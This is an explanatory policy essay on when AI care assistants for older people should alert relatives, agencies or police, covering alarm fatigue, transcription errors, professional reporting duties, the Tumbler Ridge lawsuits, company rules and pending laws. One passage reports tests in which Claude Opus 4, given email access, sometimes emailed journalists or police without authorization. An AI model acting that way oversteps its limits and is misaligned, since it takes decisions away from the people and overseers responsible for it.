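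One of the scripts also raises a problem that the test wasn't designed to measure, which is who should receive an alert. Amara, an invented 14-year-old, is suicidal and lives with an abusive father. Her mother is dead. She warns ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counts the missing alert as a failure, and somebody certainly should have helped her, but alerting her father could have made things worse. In the formula, p was close to 1 but B may have been negative, so the alert needed to go to someone else.

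### What carries over to older users

These tests don't directly measure how well Trusted Contact works for adults, who choose their own contact and receive a warning first. But both features depend on software detecting a crisis and people reviewing it quickly, so they could fail in similar ways. A daughter who helps her father name her as his contact may assume that the feature works the same day, and she may take a month without alerts as a good sign.

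Companies could fix part of this cheaply. When the user names a contact, the system could send both of them a test message and tell them when real alerts will start. Each alert should give the time of the event, since a possible fall a few minutes ago calls for a different response than one two days ago.

Suicide risk may be harder to detect in older people, many of whom talk calmly about death. Missed harms matter a great deal here, because men aged 75 and over have the highest suicide rate of any age group in the United States. A woman of 88 who has chosen her funeral hymns, given away her jewellery and told her assistant that she has had a good innings may be content, while a widower who says only that his children would manage better without him may be planning to die. A detector trained mainly on younger people's explicit messages could flag the woman but miss the widower. Developers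 should test detectors on examples of both kinds of talk, written by older people and the clinicians who treat them, and publish the rates of false alarms and missed harms separately.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in one month in five intensive care units with 461 patients. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they examined, 89% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when many alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. This might be because busy nurses have more alarms and take longer to reach them, but it is also reasonable to respond more slowly to a machine that is usually wrong.

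Rana Sampson reports in a guide for the US Department of Justice that 94% to 98% of burglar alarm calls to police are false. In 2000, Salt Lake City stopped sending officers to most burglar alarms until someone at the scene had confirmed a problem, and alarm calls fell by about 90%. If an AI company sent unchecked alerts to Adult Protective Services, agencies could likewise stop responding to its reports, including the correct ones, until someone had confirmed them.

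Alarm fatigue also undermines the threshold formula. In the example of 10,000 users, six alerts in seven are false. Relatives may rush to answer the first few but leave the next until after work. As they slow down, each correct alert prevents less harm, so B falls and the threshold rises. An alert that meets the threshold in the first month might miss it by the sixth, even though the software hasn't changed. Companies should therefore keep measuring response times, and save urgent alerts for events that need immediate action. If Joan has agreed to share it, Alison could read about a bad night's sleep in a weekly summary, and would then have more reason to pick up when her phone rings at 3 a.m.

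### Accents, hearing loss and dementia

Average accuracy can hide large differences between users. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from five large technology companies and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Today's systems are much better, but a company can't assume that they work equally well for an 85-year-old with a strong regional accent and loose dentures.

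Speech recognition can also invent words. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found that in about 1% of recordings, OpenAI's transcription program Whisper had added whole phrases or sentences that nobody said. Nearly 40% of these inventions were potentially harmful, and some described violence. They were more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, apparently because they pause for longer. People with dementia often make long pauses too. A system that searched transcripts for signs of abuse might therefore find invented threats in the transcripts of the people least able to correct them.

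Hearing loss, which affects about two-thirds of Americans over 70, also causes errors because users may not hear what the assistant says. A man who has taken out his hearing aids for the night won't hear the assistant ask if he is all right. The system would record no answer, and his son would get a call. Ruth, the former vegetarian with dementia, might hear the question but confuse it with one her sister asked in 1974 and answer that instead.

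Such differences can decide whether an alert is justified. If the false-alarm rate in the earlier example were 10% for one group of users instead of 5%, and everything else stayed the same, there would be 990 false alerts for every 80 correct ones. Only 7.5% of alerts would then be correct, which is below the 10% threshold, although the same alert would meet the threshold for other users.

Requiring stronger evidence before acting for users who are hard of hearing or have aphasia or dementia would reduce their false alarms, but they would lie on the floor for longer after a real fall. It would be fairer to improve how the assistant checks whether they need help. It could flash a lamp or shake the pillow of a user who is hard of hearing, and let a user with aphasia press a large button instead of speaking. For someone with dementia, a neighbour who has agreed to help could knock on the door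 before anyone calls an ambulance. Companies could run a practice alarm with each user at set-up to find out who needs these alternatives, and repeat it every few months as users' hearing, speech and memory change.

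## Professional duties compared with product design

Even a carefully checked alert helps only if somebody acts on it. A visiting nurse who sees bruises on a patient's arm has rules to follow, from her training, her licence and often the law. The maker of a tabletop assistant may learn about the same bruises and have no such rules. One way to fill that gap is to hold an AI that does a carer's work to a carer's duties.

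### From a carer's work to a carer's duties

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A carer who learns that someone in her care is in serious danger must act, and sometimes must tell others.
2. She has this duty because of the work she does. People confide in her, she notices changes in them, and they rely on her.
3. A care assistant AI does the same work.
4. The assistant, or the company that makes it, should therefore have the same duty.

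Carers have to act on danger, but they also have to keep confidences. If Joan's assistant had all of a nurse's duties, it would normally have to keep her fall secret from Alison. In Wisconsin, a nurse who learns that someone has stolen from a capable patient often has no duty to report it. People who want care assistants to report more may therefore find that the comparison with professional duties supports less reporting.

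The duty to report also probably doesn't come from the work alone. A hairdresser hears confidences and notices when a regular customer loses weight, yet most states don't require her to report anything. A nurse can follow up on what she learns by examining an arm, judging whether the bruises fit the patient's story and speaking to the patient alone. In *Tarasoff*, the court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and judged therapists by the standards of their profession. No profession has set a standard for what software should detect when an older woman mentions her son's temper.

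Reliance is a better reason for a duty. If a company advertises peace of mind, Alison may stop ringing her mother every evening, and Joan will then be worse off if the product fails. The company should do what it advertised, or make clear what it won't do, even if the device does none of a nurse's tasks.

How much of a carer's work an assistant does depends on the product. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Hastings Center for Bioethics, reports that the ElliQ robot can keep track of medicines and, if the user wishes, carry out health screenings for her clinicians. Nurses do both. A general chatbot has no fixed job, and the same person might use it to plan a holiday one day and describe chest pains the next.

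It makes more sense to consider each professional duty separately. Software can keep information confidential, describe its limits truthfully and offer to make a call, so its maker can reasonably have much the same duties as a nurse in those areas. Deciding whether a bruise came from a blow takes a trained person who can investigate. A company can take on that duty only by employing such people or by working with an agency that does.

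### How a nurse differs from a product

| | Visiting nurse | Care assistant AI and its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Has studied and practised under supervision, usually including how to recognise abuse | The company chooses what to train the software on and what to test |
| Discretion | Can wait a day, ask a colleague or treat an unusual case differently | The software applies its settings and a model's judgement, often with nobody watching |
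| Relationship | Knows the patient and often the family | May talk to the user every day, but she has probably never met anyone from the company |
| Licence | A state board can suspend or remove it | None |
| Personal liability | Can face discipline or a lawsuit herself | The company normally pays, and no employee may feel responsible |
| Good-faith immunity | State laws generally protect honest reporters who turn out to be wrong | It is unclear whether they protect a company that forwards an unread alert |
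| Ability to visit | Can see the patient and her home | Has to find someone else to go |
| Scale | Perhaps a few dozen patients | One setting can affect every user |
| Who pays | An employer, an insurer or a public programme | Often a relative, sometimes an agency or a public programme |

Being able to visit the older person matters most when deciding whether to report. A nurse who suspects abuse can visit and check before she tells anyone, but a company with only a transcript can only ask the user more questions or send someone a suspicion that it can't investigate.

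A nurse can lose her licence for ignoring abuse or for gossiping about a patient, so she has reason to avoid both mistakes. An AI company has no such licence, so it will tend to worry more about whichever mistake is more likely to lead to a court case.

Suppose a nurse with 30 patients and a company with 100,000 users both make one mistaken report a year for every 1,000 people. The nurse will make one about every 33 years, and the company will make 100 a year. The company is no more careless than the nurse, because its error rate is the same and each mistake does as much harm. But the company's mistakes are likely to share a cause. If its software mistakes long pauses for fear, it could misjudge thousands of users with aphasia, while a patient whose nurse misjudges her may have a doctor who understands her correctly. The company could correct all those mistakes with one update if it found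 out about them, but Adult Protective Services (APS) usually can't tell reporters how a case ended.

Immunity for honest mistakes is easier to extend to AI companies. The Senior Safe Act, a 2018 federal law, protects banks and brokers from lawsuits when trained employees report suspected exploitation of older customers in good faith and with reasonable care. Congress could protect AI companies on similar terms, which would give them a reason to have a trained person read each alert before it reached an agency.

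Public funding could have the same effect sooner. Berlinger and colleagues note that Washington State's Medicaid programme, which insures people with low incomes, began paying for ElliQ in 2026. A state that pays for a device can require a clear reporting procedure in the contract.

### When a company detects danger and stays silent

Another argument is based on what the company knows. A company that builds a detector has decided to look for danger. If the detector finds some and an employee confirms it, the company can often help with little burden to itself. Doing nothing is then a choice, and the company needs a reason for it. Most of the differences in the table don't weaken this argument, because making a phone call doesn't require a nursing degree.

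American law generally doesn't require strangers to rescue each other, so the argument is stronger in ethics than in court. It also gives clearer support for acting than for reporting. An assistant that hears about Joan's fall and offers to ring her doctor has responded to her, even though it has told nobody else. A nurse who keeps a capable patient's secret has also made a choice, usually the right one. Silence needs a reason, and an informed refusal is a good reason when the risk is the user's own but a poor one when someone else may die.

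Companies could try to avoid the argument by designing their products not to detect danger, but that choice would be hard to defend for a company that sells its product to families as a way to keep their parents safe.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Plaintiffs are now using both arguments against OpenAI. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police.

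British Columbia's government and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California federal court on 21 September. They allege that OpenAI's leaders rejected the internal recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province says "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Teachers and students who had sued earlier that month accused the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*).

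In its complaint, the province makes eight claims against OpenAI and asks for the public money spent on policing, health care and a replacement school, among other costs. Sharma (2026) explains in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the claim about failing to warn the police starts from *Tarasoff*. The province also claims "negligent undertaking", meaning that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly.

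Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a responsibility like a psychotherapist's because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role in the lives of some users, including the shooter. On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits and argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a Florida lawsuit over a 2025 university shooting, and says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

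OpenAI is right that it has no therapist's licence, but judges created the duty in *Tarasoff* and could create a new one. Basing a duty on the therapist's role is still a weak argument for a product that one person uses as a therapist and another uses to fix spreadsheets. What the employees knew is a better basis. If the allegations are true, they had read the conversations and formed a judgement. It is uncertain whether a call would have worked, since the campus police in *Tarasoff* were warned and still let the patient go.

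No court has yet decided whether an AI company has such a duty. OpenAI argued in September that the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada (MLex (2026), *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*), but the lawyer Kyla Lee points out that Canadian courts haven't settled the question for technology companies either. Most recently, a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret (Owen (2026), *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Older users should know that a judge can order the release of what they tell a chatbot.

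If the plaintiffs won on the duty to warn, the ruling would mostly concern threats to other people. It would not require a company to tell Alison about her mother's fall, but it could matter if Irene's son Peter told his own chatbot that he was going to hurt her. The negligent undertaking claim could reach further, because a company that advertises fall alerts and then runs them carelessly might face it too. Some companies would respond by promising less, but families would at least know that they needed another plan.

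The company's response in June 2025 would also be a poor model for elder care. Closing an account stops someone from using a product to plan violence, but if the maker of Maurice's assistant closed his account because he talked about suicide, he would lose his reminders and something to talk to on the same night.

### ElliQ's code of ethics

Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, publishes a code of ethics with six principles, which Berlinger and colleagues reproduce and analyse. Two of the paper's seven authors, Dor Skuler, the chief executive, and Gili Ilan, a product lead, work for the company. Berlinger and colleagues disclose that two of them helped write the documents under study. They examine what the company wrote, not how the robot behaves in people's homes, so the paper is good evidence only of the company's intentions.

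In the code, Intuition Robotics promises to share data only with "explicit and specific permission from the user", wording that also appears on its page *Building responsible AI*. While building the robot, the team discussed whether a caregiver who had paid for it should have a claim on the user's data, and decided that the user should keep control. Under this rule, Joan's assistant would not tell Alison about the fall without Joan's permission, even though Alison was paying for the assistant.

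Caregivers can't set the user's goals either. If Alison wanted her mother, Joan, to walk every day, the robot would suggest it to Joan and encourage her only if she agreed. But doctors can set some goals directly, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders, when the user connects the robot to them. The robot should avoid talking about medicines in front of guests.

None of the six principles deals with emergencies. The company promises always to act in users' best interest and to let their wishes guide every interaction. Those promises conflict when a woman with sepsis refuses to let the robot tell anyone that she is ill. A principle added in 2026 requires the user's wishes to govern the robot's unprompted suggestions "when possible", but doesn't specify when that would be impossible.

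The code is even less helpful if the user is confused. The company promises to make sure she "truly understands" what she is consenting to, but a user with delirium may be unable to understand. A robot that followed the rule literally would then share nothing about her, even if she urgently needed a doctor. Permission given in advance would solve much of this problem, but the code doesn't mention it.

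Other rules may cover some of these cases. The Robot Report describes a layer of ElliQ's software that monitors for mental health crises and responds with scripted resources approved by lawyers. This offers the user help without telling anyone else. The company's internal guide to what the robot would never say or do, even at a user's request, is unpublished, so Joan and Alison couldn't consult it before buying.

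Outsiders have little part in enforcing the code. Skuler has written that the company preferred a code to an internal "ethics police" that would have to approve every feature. Engineers may well take more interest in rules they helped write. A patient can complain about a nurse to a licensing board, but no such board exists for companion robots. Government agencies reviewed ElliQ before hosting pilots of it, but a family that buys one directly has no say in such a review. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break their public promises, which gives a published code some force.

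### Rules for models that could contact outsiders

An AI agent with access to email could report someone without any person deciding that it should. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, described tests in which it gave Claude Opus 4 email access and told it to act boldly. When the model found serious wrongdoing in these invented scenarios, it sometimes emailed journalists or the police. An agent that manages Irene's bank messages could similarly find evidence of her son's thefts.

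In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to rule out, for now, reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic accepts that such reports could be right in principle once other options have failed. But it thinks that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It concedes that an exemplary human professional might act differently, so it is openly declining to give Claude one of a professional's duties.

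The rule was written mainly with misconduct in mind, but the reasons for it apply at least as well to a user's private risks. A company can still build a fall alert on Claude, because a report that the user has agreed to and the company has set up is authorised. The constitution also requires Claude to direct people to emergency services when life is at risk, even if the business that deployed it instructs otherwise.

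OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, took a similar position in its 2025 versions. If someone reveals an intention to cause imminent harm, the model should express concern and suggest help, but it must never try to alert third parties covertly. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature fits that rule because the user has named the contact and receives a warning before the contact is alerted. OpenAI's human reviewers can still refer a user to the police.

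Both companies therefore leave the decision to people, or to a procedure that the user knows about. That is sensible while nobody has shown that models can judge capacity or abuse reliably, but somebody has to set up the procedure beforehand. If a man collapses while talking to a chatbot that has no alert function, the chatbot cannot call for help.

### The Senior Chatbot Protection Act

Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* in the US Senate in July 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its crisis rules would take effect a year after it passed. Despite its title, most of the bill would protect users of all ages.

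The bill covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations, including through a voice interface or a connected device. Joan's tabletop assistant would count, but a door sensor would not. Companies would have to design their chatbots to detect a crisis, which the bill defines as a situation in which a user expresses one of the following:

- suicidal thoughts or plans, or an intention to harm herself
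- an intention to harm others
- an imminent threat to her own or someone else's safety
- a medical emergency that needs immediate professional help

The chatbot would then have to refer the user, as appropriate, to emergency services, a human professional or a crisis line. The bill does not require the company to call any of them itself, or to tell a relative, the police or APS. Even when a user threatens someone else, the chatbot has to refer the user but nobody has to warn the victim. Because the duty depends on what a user "expresses", it also does not cover a woman who is lying silent on the floor.

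For most adults with capacity, referral is the right default because it leaves the decision with them. It works less well for users who can't follow it up. Someone with moderate dementia may forget a telephone number before she can call it. The bill requires clear and accessible notices, but requiring voice assistants to offer to place the call would help her more.

The bill would also bar advice given during a crisis on managing a medical emergency "without professional assistance". That should stop a chatbot from coaching someone through a stroke at home. But a cautious company might also withhold basic first aid advice in the minutes before an ambulance arrives, when a user has nobody else to ask.

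Separate rules apply to "high-stakes" decisions, which include major choices about health care, wills, guardianship and moving money. A chatbot that gives personal guidance on one would have to tell the user that it is not a licensed professional, that no legal privilege protects the conversation, and that they should check with an appropriate trusted person, caregiver or professional before acting. That advice could protect Leonard, whose caller told him to keep the transfer secret. It could be dangerous for Irene, because her caregiver is the son who is taking her money. The word "appropriate" gives a company room to leave the son out of the advice, which a fixed notice would not allow.

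The bill would let a company disclose a conversation where necessary to protect against "fraud, abuse, a security incident, or imminent harm". That appears to allow a report to APS about Irene. But the bill doesn't define "abuse", which technology companies often use to mean misuse of their services. If the sponsors mean the abuse of older people, they could add a few words to say so.

Under the rules on consent, users could agree to other uses of their ordinary conversations, but not of conversations about a crisis or a high-stakes decision. This would prevent a company from getting someone's agreement to sell what she says about her will. It also means that Joan's instruction to call Alison after a bad fall would probably have to count as part of the service she requested, or as protection against imminent harm. Either reading seems reasonable, but a clause on trusted contacts would remove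 the doubt.

The bill's annual reports may be its most useful part for research. Companies would count serious incidents, with separate figures for users aged 75 to 84 and 85 or over where they already know the user's age. They would also report whether users were referred to crisis services and, where known, whether those users followed up. Almost nobody publishes such figures now. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the rules, with penalties of up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation. A company would usually get 60 days to fix a first violation, unless it had created a substantial risk of imminent harm. The bill would preserve existing legal claims, so it would not block lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge.

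### State laws on companion chatbots

States have moved faster than Congress to regulate companion chatbots. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count 12 states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

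All 12 require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis or mental health services. Several also cover risks such as violence to others, severe emotional crises or eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a procedure for users who show severe or repeated signs of crisis. In Oregon, companies must use clinical expertise to decide what more the chatbot should do for someone who keeps talking about suicide after receiving crisis information.

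Those procedures could lead a company to bring in a person, but Tobey and colleagues describe no general duty to tell a relative or APS, and no duty to act when a user reveals that someone is abusing her. Ten of the laws give extra protection to children, but Tobey and colleagues mention nothing comparable for older people. These laws would therefore give an 85-year-old woman less protection if she typed that her son hits her than if she typed that she wanted to die.

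The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and maintain a relationship over time, which describes ElliQ better than a general assistant. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover anything that simulates human conversation. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions. The maker of a medication reminder that also chats might have to read 12 definitions to find out where it has duties.

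### One disclosure to three listeners

Suppose Irene asks Peter for her bank card back, and he grabs her arm hard enough to bruise it. The next day she describes this and says, "Please don't tell anyone." She has capacity, and nobody has threatened her into silence. The table shows who would have to report this if she lived in Wisconsin or Rhode Island. Wisconsin's law lists certain professions and gives weight to a capable person's judgement, while Rhode Island's applies to "any person".

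| Whom she tells | Who learns of it | Wisconsin | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visiting nurse | The nurse | Probably no duty, but the nurse may report | The nurse must report |
| A device from a licensed home care agency | The software, then whoever at the agency reads the alert | Probably no duty, for the same reason, but the employee may report | An employee who reads the alert must report |
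| A general chatbot | Probably no human being | No duty, because the company is not on the list | Unclear for the company. An employee who read it would probably have to report |

The nurse can look at the bruise and check for others. She can send Peter out for milk and ask Irene whether he has done this before and whether she is afraid of him. If Irene is afraid, the nurse has a stronger reason to report, even in Wisconsin. In Rhode Island she could make the required call with Irene beside her, and in either state she can come back on Thursday.

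When the agency supplies the device, the maker may assume that the agency reads its alerts, while the agency assumes that the software would ring if anything were urgent. If Irene speaks on a Friday evening, her words may go unread until Monday. The agency should act, because it has accepted her as a client, has staff who can visit, and still has a duty to take reasonable care of her after supplying a device. Its contract with the maker should state who reads alerts, including at weekends, and how quickly.

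The agency's ordinary routine could also make things worse. Its file may list Peter as the family contact, and if a coordinator rings him to ask about the bruise, he would learn that Irene has talked. The coordinator should send the nurse to see Irene before contacting him.

If Irene is using a general chatbot, she will most likely be the only person in a position to act. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact covers only suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI's reviewers look for users who plan to hurt others, so her message fits neither system. The state chatbot laws wouldn't help her, since she hasn't mentioned harming herself. The Senate bill would require the chatbot to refer her to help if her message described an imminent threat to her safety, but a bruise from yesterday might not qualify.

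Because no one else will read her message, the chatbot's reply matters more. It should ask whether she is safe now and whether Peter can see the screen, and tell her plainly that it has not alerted anyone. It can explain how to delete the conversation and how to reach the police or APS. It could also suggest that she show the bruise to her nurse, but if she lives in Rhode Island, it should first tell her that the nurse would have to report it.
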